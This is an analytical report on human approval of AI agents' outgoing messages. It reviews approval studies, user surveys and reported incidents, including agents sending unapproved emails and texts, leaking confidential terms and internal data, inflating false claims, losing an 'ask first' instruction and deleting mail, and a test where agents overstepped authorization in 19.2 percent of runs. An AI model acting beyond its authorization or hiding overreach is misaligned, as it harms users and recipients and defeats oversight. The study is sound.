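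The test environment is probably the study's biggest weakness as a guide to ordinary behavior. The testers had neither their own code nor their own employer's data at risk, so approving a destructive command was less careless than it would otherwise have been. Of the developers Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 82.2 percent said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 30.8 percent said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual.

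Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it published in the announcement that made the automated check Claude Code's default. That interest is a reason to want a replication, but it doesn't justify dismissing a gap of 75 percentage points.

The comparison is also limited to clearly dangerous commands. Anthropic had earlier tested the check on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the check missed 17 percent of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. For example, one user's request to "clean up" a proposed code change didn't clearly permit Claude to overwrite the project's history.

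Email constantly raises such questions of consent. For example, "Sort this out with the landlord" might or might not authorize the agent to accept a rent increase. Anthropic concedes that switching to the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. The tester study suggests that few paid testers are this careful, but it does not show how common such care is among people reading their own mail.

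### Flagged sessions in real use

Anthropic also compared the two arrangements in real projects, using Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data for training and analysis. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 0 was a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, 7 was damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 was irreversible harm to a whole company.

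Harmful actions rated 7 or higher for severity that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of sessions in Auto mode. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level that Anthropic tested.

These users had real work at stake, so the comparison avoids the main weakness of the tester study. But auto mode was still optional, and the people who turned it on may have had different projects or more experience.

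The percentages also describe only the flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how often the safety system flagged sessions in each mode. Suppose 10,000 sessions ran in each mode, and the system flagged 100 of the manual ones and 300 of the Auto mode ones. The published figures would then mean about six seriously harmful sessions with manual approval and about seven in Auto mode, so Auto mode's advantage would disappear. The comparison is therefore useful support for the experiment but weak evidence about the overall risk.

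It is even less informative about ordinary email, because a reply that accepts a meeting on the wrong date would score very low on a scale designed around deleted databases and leaked source code.

### Prompts about messages, purchases and private data

Two smaller studies used tasks closer to those of an email agent, and their participants caught far more.

| Study | Reviewers | Actions reviewed | Bad actions shown to each person | Bad actions caught |
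|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | Coding commands | 1 per session | 13.6% |
| *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* | 34 people outside the software industry | Everyday errands, including messages | 7 of 18 | 59.7% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 volunteers | Email, documents and purchasing | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
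| Hossain and colleagues, fullest prompt | 20 volunteers | Email, documents and purchasing | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

In the second study in the table, participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day of travel and errands, and seven of its actions went beyond what they had asked for. Of the 34 people who were asked to approve each action individually, 7 allowed an unrequested public post announcing that they were traveling, while 30 allowed an unrequested phone call to the airport to confirm a flight. Both actions would communicate with someone on the user's behalf, so the difference suggests that participants read the prompts at least well enough to tell an embarrassing message from a helpful one.

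Participants who approved the assistant's call to the airport may have made a sensible choice, although the researchers counted the approval as a failure. The assistant had not been told to call, but many travelers would be glad that it did. Excluding the phone call, participants blocked about 68 percent of the unrequested actions. They spent about eight seconds on each prompt on average.

Asking people to approve fewer actions did not make them more selective. In another group, an automated check let eight harmless actions through and asked participants about only the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones. They approved 46.1 percent of the unrequested actions, compared with 40.3 percent among people who answered all 18 prompts. The difference is small, but it is the opposite of what one would expect if people used the attention they saved to examine the remaining requests. The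 session lasted only about 11 minutes, so it could not test whether fewer prompts help over weeks of use.

Some people also approved actions they had earlier ruled out. A third group, which set standing rules before the day began, approved 24 of 56 unrequested actions of a type to which they had answered "never" in a questionnaire minutes before. The study can't show whether they changed their minds on seeing the details or just clicked through. Either way, what people say about permissions in general doesn't reliably predict what they will do when a specific request appears.

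Hossain and colleagues tested what happens when the approval prompt contains more information. Their 80 volunteers made 960 decisions. One scenario shows why a short prompt can fail. A user wants an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices, and the agent asks to send a file called report.csv. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so even a careful reader of the prompt could not tell that the file contains the raw invoice data.

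With an ordinary prompt, participants approved 55 percent of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43.3 percent. Adding the user's original instruction and a full log of the agent's steps reduced it to 32.5 percent, and reorganizing the same facts around the result of the action reduced it to 24.2 percent. The last reduction is uncertain because the researchers' adjusted estimate is also compatible with no effect. The overall trend suggests that some approvals that look careless happen because people lack information.

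Better prompts take longer to read. The median decision took 33.2 seconds with the fullest prompt and 16.3 seconds with the ordinary one, which is close to the 15 seconds in the worked example. Under that example's assumptions, the extra 17 seconds are worth it only if a bad message costs more than about $460. Participants who saw the fullest prompt also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests, 85.8 percent instead of 91.7 percent, and each wrong refusal would add to the cost. A detailed approval screen therefore makes more sense for emailing an attachment to an auditor than for replying about a plumber.

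The catch rates in both studies are probably higher than they would be for everyday email. Between 39 and 50 percent of the prompts involved unsafe or unrequested actions, so participants had reason to expect them. Research on rare targets suggests that people would probably miss more if only one draft in 500 were bad. But neither study asked people to review messages to someone they knew, and people could be more careful with those.

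### Do people read messages to their own clients more carefully?

The closest evidence from real work comes from hospitals and clinics where AI drafts replies to patients' messages. Clinicians can edit the draft or ignore it and write their own reply. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of live and simulated systems. In the live systems that reported usage, clinicians used between about 12 and 36 percent of the drafts. In one of these systems, they used only 2.6 percent of the drafts with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also reports that drafts in real-world pilots almost always needed editing before clinicians could send them.

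These figures are far from the 97 percent approval rate in Claude Code. They show that people don't accept whatever an AI writes when the message goes to their own patient under their own name. In one randomized study that Hu and colleagues reviewed, doctors with access to drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying. In examples from the study, they kept the draft's pleasantries and substantially changed the rest.

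The low usage may have other causes. The drafts came mostly from GPT-4, a model far weaker than those of late 2026, and many may have been poor. A clinician who ignores a draft may not have read it. The design also matters, because approving a command in Claude Code takes one click and refusing it holds up the work, whereas a clinician can leave a draft unused and carry on as before. An email agent that shows a finished reply next to a "Send" button is closer to Claude Code in this respect.

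Usage figures also don't measure the catch rate. Clinicians edit most drafts, but a clinician could rewrite the opening of a draft and miss a wrong dose further down. In a simulated study of cancer care covered by the same review, about 7 percent of the AI drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death if left uncorrected.

Outside medicine, most of the evidence is self-reported. One participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' preliminary interviews said they would not use AI output directly for a high-priority task. Another described checking an AI's work at first, then handing the task over once it seemed to be doing a good job. These two habits conflict when someone writes to an important client every week and the agent has a long record of good replies.

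Clinicians also decide whether to answer. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 health professionals in New York, who used 19.4 percent of the drafts. The system drafted a reply to every incoming message, including the 80 percent that received no response. Some of those patients may have needed an answer, and staff may have dealt with others by phone or at an appointment. An agent that sent every draft without approval would have answered every message.

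## What users say they want from agents that send messages

Many people want an agent's help with email, but it is hard to tell how many want it to send messages they haven't read, because most surveys cover writing or agents in general, not whether the user or the agent sends the message.

### Help with email and unsupervised sends

In March 2026, 30.1 percent of consumers who had used AI for at least one personal task had used it to draft texts or emails, according to the payments news and research publisher PYMNTS. This figure shows demand for drafts, but it doesn't distinguish people who send the drafts themselves from people whose agents send them.

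Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults for *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*. They asked each respondent to consider one task from each of nine areas of life. For each task, respondents were to suppose that an AI system could do it completely and answer the question "how much of the task would you want it to do?" For communication, 25.3 percent of answers were "the entire amount", the highest share of the nine areas. The average was 15.0 percent.

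The 25.3 percent figure does not measure how many respondents wanted an agent to send their email, because it combines five communication tasks: drafting messages, translating, summarizing conversations, scheduling appointments and dealing with customer service. Each respondent saw one of the five at random, so only about 58 people would have considered drafting. Even they may have wanted the AI to do all of the drafting but not send the message.

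Scheduling an appointment is closer to sending messages, because the agent has to contact somebody. In 76.8 percent of usable answers about scheduling, respondents wanted the AI to do the task or produce the result itself. One person wanted the agent to coordinate times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often favor "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and the person keeps the important decisions. Yet across all tasks, respondents explicitly kept approval, review or another form of final say in only 8.8 percent of answers. The question didn't mention approval, so leaving it out doesn't mean they agreed to give it up, but the answers are weak evidence that people generally prefer bounded autonomy.

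The closest figure from a large survey comes from the consulting firm EY's *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* (2026), in which 34 percent of respondents said they would prefer an AI assistant to contact customer service and fix problems without intervention. EY presents this as a familiar, low-risk case. A help desk is also more forgiving than most recipients, so the tenant might be happy to let an agent argue with her phone company but not with her landlord.

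EY's *Autonomous AI is no longer theoretical as adoption grows* (2026) reports that 16 percent of people surveyed in 23 markets had used AI that acts without human involvement in the past six months. Some of them may have had little choice, because most of the agents that Zhou and colleagues reviewed in 2025 ran from start to finish and left the user to inspect the result.

### What people say about sending specifically

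For *Assistant or Actor?*, a study at Virginia Tech, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science undergraduates do five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. In one task, OpenClaw emailed a professor from a test account to ask for clarification, without showing the student the message first. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting. Ratings averaged 4.65 for the email task and between 2.40 and 2.85 for each of the other four.

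All 20 students objected that the agent hadn't asked for confirmation before sending the email, though most thought the email itself was adequate or good. One had told OpenClaw to send the email once it was written and still thought a person should have reviewed it first. Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for cases like this, where the user accepts the quality of the work but regrets that the agent did it without asking.

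High stakes alone did not make students want approval. The researchers designed choosing which file to hand in for a grade as the highest-stakes task, but it had the lowest score, 2.40. OpenClaw only named the file, so the student could check it before submitting anything. The researchers suspect that students reacted to the email because it reached another person and could not be recalled, but acknowledge that the two tasks differ in too many ways to prove it.

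Each student sent one email, to a professor, with an agent they had never used before. Approval takes very little effort in that situation, so the study cannot show what the same students would want after 500 emails. It does suggest that technical knowledge alone doesn't stop people from wanting to approve messages. In the screening survey of 64 students, 42 percent were comfortable sharing control with an automated system, 33 percent preferred mostly manual control and 6 percent preferred full delegation. Even that small minority could send a vendor many complaints. If a vendor had ten million users with the same preferences, 600,000 of them would want full delegation.

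People outside the software industry were also reluctant to waive approval in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 35 participants set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. For sending or publishing information, 31 chose "ask". Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask" and 10 were "allow".

Some of these participants may have chosen "ask" because one rule had to cover very different messages. They had earlier judged two examples of each kind of action, and in 66 of the 140 cases they answered the two examples differently. In 53 of those 66 cases, they chose "ask" as the rule. For a tenant who would let an agent confirm a dentist's appointment but not answer her landlord, "ask" is the best option if one rule must cover all messages. The paper suggests a narrower rule, in which the system could offer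 to stop asking about a particular recipient after the user has approved several messages to that recipient.

### Predicting what a user would permit

An agent could also try to learn a user's preferences from past decisions. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this for access to data in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, but they excluded agents' actions in the outside world, such as sending messages.

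Researchers recruited 205 people in the United States through the survey platform Prolific and asked them to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 questions about whether the assistant could share data with a tool, such as a travel booking service, to fulfill a request. The options were to always share, share but ask next time, refuse but ask next time, or never share. In five questions, the assistant included data that the task did not need.

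Participants' willingness to share data varied with the subject of the request and the sensitivity of the data. They chose "always share" in 55.6 percent of decisions about entertainment and 22.2 percent of those about finance. They withheld Social Security numbers in about 46 percent of cases where the task needed them, but almost never withheld meeting details. People who knew more about AI and used it more gave more standing permission, and older people gave less. Wheeler and colleagues found that respondents who trusted the agent, or had already used AI for a task, wanted it to do more of that task. Experience may make people more willing to delegate, or people who are already willing may try AI sooner.

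For data shared with an email tool at work, 27.7 percent of decisions were "always share" and 53.6 percent were to share but ask next time. Text messaging was similar, at 29.2 and 51.4 percent. In both cases, users most often approved sharing only once, which is much like confirming each message before an agent sends it.

Wu and colleagues then built a model to predict these decisions. It gives a language model some of the user's earlier choices and combines the language model's prediction with the choices of similar participants. The combined model was right 85.1 percent of the time overall and 94.4 percent of the time on its most confident predictions. Without any history from the user, its accuracy was 66.9 percent.

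An accuracy of 85.1 percent means about one wrong prediction in seven. If that rate carried over to email, which the researchers did not test, the user in the worked example would get about six wrong decisions a day among her 40 messages. Some of the correct predictions would also be unhelpful, because the model copies users' choices, including bad ones. When participants mistakenly believed that the assistant needed a piece of data, they shared it 78.2 percent of the time. Correctly predicting that the tenant would let her agent answer the landlord also doesn't establish whether Thursday is the right day.

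Whether people will let an agent send a message also depends on what it reveals. In *It's My Agent, Not Me*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed 169 people different versions of messages that disclosed private information. Participants who judged messages that an AI agent would share automatically were less willing to accept names and other identifying details than those who judged messages from a person. Every scenario broke an ordinary privacy norm, so the study provides little evidence about routine messages, such as a reply to a plumber. Still, a user might reasonably want to approve any message that names a third person.

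### Requests, complaints and purchases

Users also post about what they want without being surveyed. These posts show what users choose to complain about, but they are weaker evidence than surveys of how common a view is, because people who are annoyed or excited post more than people who are content.

One ChatGPT user posted a request titled *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions* on OpenAI's forum. The user kept a list of software tasks in Notion, a note-taking and database app, and ChatGPT asked for confirmation every time it updated a field. The user always approved, so the prompts only slowed the work down. The user asked for an exemption that people must turn on and can revoke, perhaps limited to selected pages or to the next 30 minutes. The user accepted that confirmation makes sense for risky actions, listed "external sharing" separately from routine updates,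 and did not ask for an agent that could email anyone without approval.

In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 73,093 Reddit posts by people who had used or tried to use OpenClaw, based on what each user cared about and whether the agent had provided it. Users got what they wanted in 77.3 percent of posts about the agent operating autonomously, but in only a minority of posts about supervising it. This is consistent with people finding supervision a chore, but a complaint about supervision can also come from someone whose agent didn't stop when told to. The posts also cover other uses of OpenClaw, such as writing code, so they cannot show how many users wanted fewer approval prompts before the agent sent a message.

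Anthropic announced in August 2026 that Claude could send email through Gmail. TechRadar's *'I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply'* reports that some users supported the feature and others strongly opposed it. One joked that the hard part would be "the apology email it sends next". Another worried that Claude would reveal costs, or one client's intellectual property to another client, and did not want Claude to write the replies at all. Asking for approval before sending would not resolve that last objection. TechRadar's headline said that Claude could send "without asking for permission", but Claude asked for approval by default, so some people may have misunderstood the feature they objected to.

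Paying customers offer a different kind of evidence because they have spent money on the product. In Platformer's *Town's CEO on the self-organizing company*, Jean-Denis Greze describes an assistant that connects to a user's email and calendar and costs most customers $49 to $59 a month. He had worried that mothers would find it too expensive. One told him that it saved her more time than her monthly $75 manicure took, and that it was worth $600 a year to her to be rid of chores such as handling school emails and copying lists of children's sports practices into a calendar.

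She paid to save time, and she saved it with a product that does not email outsiders on its own. Greze calls automatic external sending "quite dangerous", and Town gives its agent no tool for it. Executive assistants, one of Town's largest groups of users, like getting a first draft that they only have to adjust before sending. Greze has an interest in defending his design, and his customers might pay more for an agent that also sent the replies. But the example shows that an assistant can save enough time to be worth buying without sending messages unsupervised.

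Town's customers are also unusually willing to pay. In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, the median price for automating a communication task was $5 a month, and only about 5% of answers across all tasks were above $60. Town handles many tasks, so the prices aren't directly comparable, but its subscribers probably value their time, or dislike their email, more than most people.

### Why people ask for approval and then stop giving it attention

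The same person can sincerely say in a survey that she wants to approve messages before an agent sends them, and later turn approval off. Both choices are reasonable for the messages she has in mind at the time. A survey question about sending email covers every email she might ever send, and she probably thinks of the worst ones, such as a careless reply to her boss or a medical letter forwarded to the wrong person. She decides about standing permission later, perhaps after weeks of correct replies, when the message awaiting approval is another harmless note to the plumber.

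People answering a survey also don't have to spend the time that approval takes, which is about 61 hours a year in the worked example. The Virginia Tech students had not yet answered an approval prompt, while the ChatGPT user with the Notion list had already answered the same one repeatedly.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect, since none of these studies followed people from a survey answer through months of use. Part of the gap also appears much faster than the explanation predicts. In the study of standing rules, participants approved 66.8 percent of the unrequested actions that their own "ask" rules sent back to them. This happened within one short session, so weeks of routine cannot account for it. However, those approvals don't necessarily contradict the rules, because a person can want to be consulted and still say yes. Cautious survey respondents and people who turn off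 approval in real products may also be mostly different people.

People can also be wrong about why they want AI help. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people who handle email at work to compare pairs of hypothetical emails and pick the one they would rather have AI draft. Participants later ranked urgency as the most important factor, but it had no measurable effect on their 750 choices. The effort of writing the email mattered most. A rule based on their stated rankings predicted 57.7 percent of the choices, slightly fewer than the 58.9 percent predicted by a rule that weighted all four factors equally.

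These choices concerned drafting, and urgency may matter more for sending, where waiting for approval can delay a finished reply for hours. Still, if a vendor asked users which messages should skip approval, many might name the urgent ones even though they most want to delegate the tedious ones.

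## Reported cases of messages sent without approval

Between November 2025 and August 2026, several people publicly described AI agents sending messages that no one had approved. Most accounts rely on a single witness, and some leave it unclear what the user had allowed the agent to do. They are useful evidence of how such messages come to be sent and how people respond, but not of how often this happens.

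### An email from an investor's account

Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of the venture capital firm Moxxie Ventures, was an early tester of Instinct, an invitation-only personal assistant from the startup Spear Street Technology. Users text Instinct a task, such as clearing an inbox or booking a flight, and it does the work in their accounts. Stanton had connected her email. She didn't say in her public post whether Instinct had a send confirmation or whether she had told it to ask first, but she clearly expected it to ask. She may have formally allowed much more, because Instinct's terms let the agent enter into "agreements, commitments, or transactions" that bind the user, according to Captain Compliance's *Instinct's AI Assistant Can Book the Table*.

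On August 21, 2026, Instinct sent an email from Stanton's account without checking with her, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674*. Stanton called the email innocuous and did not identify the recipient. The only harm she reported was to her trust in the agent. The AI Downside's *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026) quotes her conclusion that "one unauthorized action can reset that trust to zero." She told Instinct that it had broken her trust, and she disconnected her email.

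According to the AI Incident Database, Spear Street Technology later said that it took testers' security concerns seriously and had changed Instinct to block certain actions. The entry does not list those actions, so it is unclear whether Instinct now requires approval before it sends an email.

Requiring confirmation before sending would probably not have changed this email, since Stanton thought it was harmless and might well have approved it. She objected to not being asked. The Virginia Tech students had the same objection when OpenClaw emailed a professor, even though most of them thought the email was fine.

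Even a harmless email can be expensive if it makes the user give up the agent. Suppose an agent saves a user half an hour on each of 20 working days a month, and her time is worth $60 an hour. Disconnecting it for a month costs her $600, far more than the $156 break-even damage for an attentive reader in the worked example. This loss mostly affects people who do not realize their agent can send without asking, because a user who knowingly turned off send confirmation would not be surprised by an unapproved email.

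The incident had no visible effect on Instinct's ability to raise money. The company was valued at $2.5 billion in August. About five weeks after the email, it raised $1 billion at a $10 billion valuation, according to Dotson's *Everyday personal AI assistant startup Instinct raises $1B at $10B valuation* (2026). The funding round doesn't show how many testers disconnected their email as Stanton did.

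### More than 500 text messages

Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, began using the open-source agent OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. At first it emailed him a news digest every morning at 5:30. He then gave it access to iMessage. Boyd told Bloomberg that OpenClaw sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and also spammed random contacts (Bloomberg Law, *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages*, 2026).

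*OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026), a Bloomberg article reprinted by The Star, doesn't report what the messages contained or whether Boyd had asked OpenClaw to write to anyone. He reported no loss of money or work, so the known harm is the nuisance to his wife and the other recipients. Boyd decided that the software "wasn't buggy" but dangerous, and he added his own security patches to its code.

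OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Bloomberg that the tool and its security were unfinished. He said the main security breaches came from users who had not read the guidelines, although he accepted that no setup is perfectly secure. He had also brought in a security expert. His comments were about OpenClaw's security in general, and the article mentions no change to how it sends messages.

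Send confirmation would have let Boyd stop the messages at the first one. The software limits that Nylas recommends would also have helped. If OpenClaw had been able to message only Boyd and his wife, his other contacts would have received nothing. With a cap of 50 messages an hour, 500 messages would have taken about ten hours to send, giving Boyd time to notice.

Boyd was also lucky that many of the messages came to him. If OpenClaw had written only to his contacts, he might not have learned of the problem until one of them complained.

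### Confidential terms in a takeover pitch

In November 2025, Sridhar Vembu of the Indian software company Zoho described two emails from a startup. In the first, the founder asked whether Zoho could acquire the company, and mentioned another interested buyer and the price it offered. In the second, the founder's "browser AI agent" apologized for disclosing confidential information and said it was at fault, according to NDTV.

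Vembu did not name the founder or the startup, as Business Today's *'It was my fault'* (2025) notes. Vembu, the recipient, is therefore the only source for the account, and nobody outside the startup knows what the founder had allowed the agent to do. Business Today says the apology was sent without the founder's direct input. This is plausible, but Vembu could not have known it from the emails.

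It is even less clear who wrote the first email. The agent may have written both messages. The founder may have written the pitch, and the agent may then have found it in the mailbox and apologized for it. Or the founder may have written the pitch, regretted it, and told the agent to take the blame. The agent's confession is weak evidence that it wrote the pitch, because a language model can write a convincing apology for something it didn't do.

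If the agent wrote the pitch, a founder who read the draft could have removed the rival's price. If the founder wrote it, requiring approval for the agent's messages would have stopped only the apology. But the apology was also damaging, because it revealed to Vembu that the information was secret and suggested that it was genuine.

The disclosure may have weakened the startup's position with both buyers. Disclosing such details often breaches confidentiality agreements, according to The Week's *"It was my fault" AI agent leaks biz secrets to Zoho's Vembu* (2025). None of the reports of the disclosure mentions a lost deal, a legal claim, or any change by the founder or the maker of the agent.

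### Unrequested emails from the AI Village

In its AI Village experiment, the nonprofit Sage gives a group of AI agents their own computers, a group chat and a shared goal. The agents send emails from their own addresses, so they do not act for an individual user as Stanton's did. Sage publishes records of what they do, so these emails are much better documented than the other cases.

Sage gave each agent a Google account with Gmail and goals such as reducing global poverty. Over two weeks, four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and game journalists to promote a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits and, later, a puzzle game. Most of the emails contained factual errors, according to AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

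The errors grew as the agents wrote more emails. The charity Heifer International declined in both of its replies. An agent told the others that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool. Over tens of emails, the agents inflated this into a claim that Heifer was deploying the tool around the world. A person approving the first few emails might have missed the problem, because a mild exaggeration is much less alarming than a false claim that a charity has adopted a product. In the emails about the game, the agents were fairly accurate at first and typically departed from the facts after five to ten emails.

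At Christmas 2025, Sage gave the agents the goal "Do random acts of kindness". Claude Opus 4.5 chose to thank well-known programmers, including Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language. Willison (2025) reconstructed the episode from Sage's records in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*. The agent found Pike's address in the technical details of a code contribution. It spent about six minutes filling in the address, subject and body, and noted three times that it had not yet sent the email. A person could have reviewed the email during these pauses, but nobody was there to do so. The agent then sent the email and checked its Sent folder to confirm.

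Pike wrote that he couldn't remember the last time he had been so angry. Two of the other programmers the agents had emailed, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, also complained, according to the AI Village summary quoted in It's FOSS's *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious*. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, thought the emails had wasted little of anyone's time, but acknowledged that people had reacted more negatively than the team would have predicted.

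Sage responded by telling the agents not to send unsolicited emails. Binksmith conceded that Sage should probably have done this during the earlier poverty campaign. Sage later introduced a form of send confirmation, which Binksmith describes in *How the AI Village works*. Before contacting a real person, an agent must submit the recipient and the content to Sage, which approves the message only if it expects it to provide substantial value to the recipient. Agents can still reply without approval to people who have written to them. Sage made the change because agents often overestimated how much their messages would help people, or didn't consider it at all.

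In ordinary send confirmation, a user mainly considers whether the message serves her, whereas Sage's rule has Sage judge whether it serves the recipient. Another difference is that both the rule and any refusal reach the agents as instructions. Willison pointed out about the earlier ban that an agent with free use of a computer could sign up for another email account. Sage can therefore review outreach through the approval tool only if the agents use it.

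### How an instruction to ask first can disappear

Summer Yue, a Meta researcher, was using OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete. She had told it to wait, but it deleted her email. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), she explained that her inbox was so large that OpenClaw condensed the session and lost her instruction. OpenClaw sent no messages in this case, but the same failure could cause an agent to send them without approval.

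The workflow had succeeded for weeks on a small test inbox, which Yue admitted had made her overconfident. On her real inbox, OpenClaw deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. She used her phone to tell it to stop, but it continued until she reached her computer and shut it down. OpenClaw then sent her an apology and a message that it had saved a permanent rule to get explicit approval first. Like her original instruction, that rule was only text for the model to follow. If Yue had asked OpenClaw to draft replies and it had lost the same instruction, it could have sent them, unless the software itself held each message for approval.

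### Documented and feared damage

Damage from unsupervised sends can be sorted into unwanted contact, disclosure, embarrassment and lost trust in the agent. Many accounts mix up what happened with what might have happened. Two public registers classify Stanton's email differently. The AI Incident Database lists it as an incident. An AI-generated entry in a monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, calls it a hazard because nobody had documented actual harm. That entry, *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data*, does not represent the OECD's official view. The classification depends largely on whether lost trust counts as harm.

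Unwanted contact is the best documented kind of case, because recipients can report it themselves. Besides Pike and Boyd's contacts, the security expert Bruce Schneier describes receiving such messages in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. Not every recipient is angry. The academic Henry Shevlin told Fast Company that an email from an autonomous agent took him aback, but that it discussed his recent paper in quite a sophisticated way. After he posted about it, more agents emailed him with questions. Each message takes little of a recipient's time, but an agent can contact hundreds of people at almost no cost.

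Only a few cases of agents disclosing private information are documented, and none has a known financial cost. Vembu received a rival's offer price, and Shane Mac's colleagues saw his bank balance when his agent posted it in the company's Slack. In a third case, an OpenClaw agent that apparently had access to a cybersecurity firm's internal intelligence platform published material from it on ClawdINT, a public site where agents post analyses. Olejnik recounts in *When your AI agent publishes internal data* that someone from the organization behind the platform asked him to remove the material, which he did immediately. The agent named its source correctly and wrote a good analysis, but it treated internal material as something it could publish.

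Other reports describe only a risk or lack details. According to Captain Compliance, startup founder Alex Cohen deleted his Instinct account after seeing how easily someone could manipulate the agent through an email, but he did not report any stolen data. The head of threat intelligence at the security company Armis told Bloomberg that attackers had breached some of its customers through OpenClaw. He gave no details, so it is unclear whether the agent had sent a message.

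There is little direct evidence of embarrassment. Mac's colleagues saw his finances and Vembu's correspondent looked careless, but neither account describes how the relationships fared afterwards. None of the people in these cases reported losing a client, a job or a friend over a message their agent sent. Such losses could easily go unreported, since few people would want to announce them.

Tom's Hardware reported that an OpenClaw agent published a post attacking a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular charting program, who had rejected its code. The maintainer worried that an employer's AI might find the post and judge him by it, but nobody has reported that this happened. According to AI Weirdness, someone claiming to be the agent's operator said six days later that they had not directed it to write attacks. If that is true, the operator might have stopped the post had it needed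 approval. But nobody has confirmed the person's identity, and an operator facing public anger has reason to deny giving the order.

Lost trust is easier to document when a user acts on it. Stanton disconnected her email and Cohen deleted his account. Boyd also lost confidence in OpenClaw, but he responded by modifying it. Losing trust can be useful because it is how a user learns to give a poor agent less access. But it is wasteful if she gives up a good agent after one harmless surprise that a confirmation prompt would have prevented.

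### Why public cases are a skewed sample

The people who reported these cases include an investor, a software executive, a famous programmer and an alignment researcher at Meta. They have large audiences, and journalists notice when something odd happens to them. A tenant whose agent agrees to the wrong day with her landlord would probably apologize and never mention it publicly.

At the error rate in the worked example, a million users' agents would write 80,000 bad drafts a day. Even if the true rate were a thousand times lower, they would write 80 a day, far more than the handful of incidents that became widely known over nine months. The small number of public cases is therefore weak evidence that sending without approval is safe. The cases themselves are equally weak evidence that it is dangerous, because nobody posts about the thousands of messages that went out correctly.

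Selective reporting also probably makes disclosure of confidential information look rarer, relative to unwanted contact, than it is. Recipients have no reason to keep an annoying email secret, but a company whose agent reveals a confidential price has a strong reason to keep quiet. Vembu reported the startup's disclosure as its recipient, and Olejnik reported the security firm's as the owner of the site where the material appeared. Neither named the organization whose information had leaked. If the recipient of confidential information says nothing, even the sender may never find out about the disclosure.

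SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns* summarizes TechCrunch's report about Instinct, and the AI Incident Database's entry lists only that report. Both trace back to Stanton's post about one email, so they describe the same case and don't independently confirm it.

Some accounts also make agents' unsupervised activity seem larger or more certain than the evidence supports. The OECD entry refers to "emails" sent without consent, although Stanton described only one. AI Village's account of its outreach, as Willison quoted it in December 2025, said the agents had sent about 300 emails. The account now says they attempted to send that many and only a few dozen reached a person. Headlines about Vembu attributed the leak to an AI agent, even though he said the first email came from the founder.

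### How often agents exceed their authority in tests

A test can provide a rate because researchers count every run, including those in which nothing goes wrong. The 19.2 percent figure comes from a test that Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) conducted at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon for *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. They started with 44 real cases, from social media, news reports, policy documents and research, in which an agent had gone beyond its user's instructions. For each case, they wrote down the instruction, what would count as completing the task, and which actions the user had not authorized. They then varied the setting, the stakes and the source of pressure to create 286 tasks in ten areas, including personal life and office work.

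In one task, the user asks an agent to find out why a program won't compile and to consult a forum, but has not authorized it to post there. In one run, the agent posted a reply containing sensitive code and then gave the user the correct fix. Someone who saw only the answer would have thought everything had gone well.

The simulated workspace did not block unauthorized actions, because the researchers wanted to know whether agents would hold back on their own. Every task could be completed without overstepping. Agents could contact a simulated user, who replied only when asked and refused anything outside the original request. Four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort, attempted every task in three software frameworks, for 6,864 runs in total. Another model judged whether the agent had overstepped, and its verdicts matched a human reviewer's on 97 of 100 sampled runs.

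Agents took an unauthorized action in 1,315 runs, or 19.2 percent. The rate ranged from 10.5 percent for the best combination of model, effort and framework to 26.6 percent for the worst. More reasoning made almost no difference overall. The rate was about the same, 19.1 percent, in runs where the agent completed the task, so completing the task doesn't show that an agent stayed within its authority.

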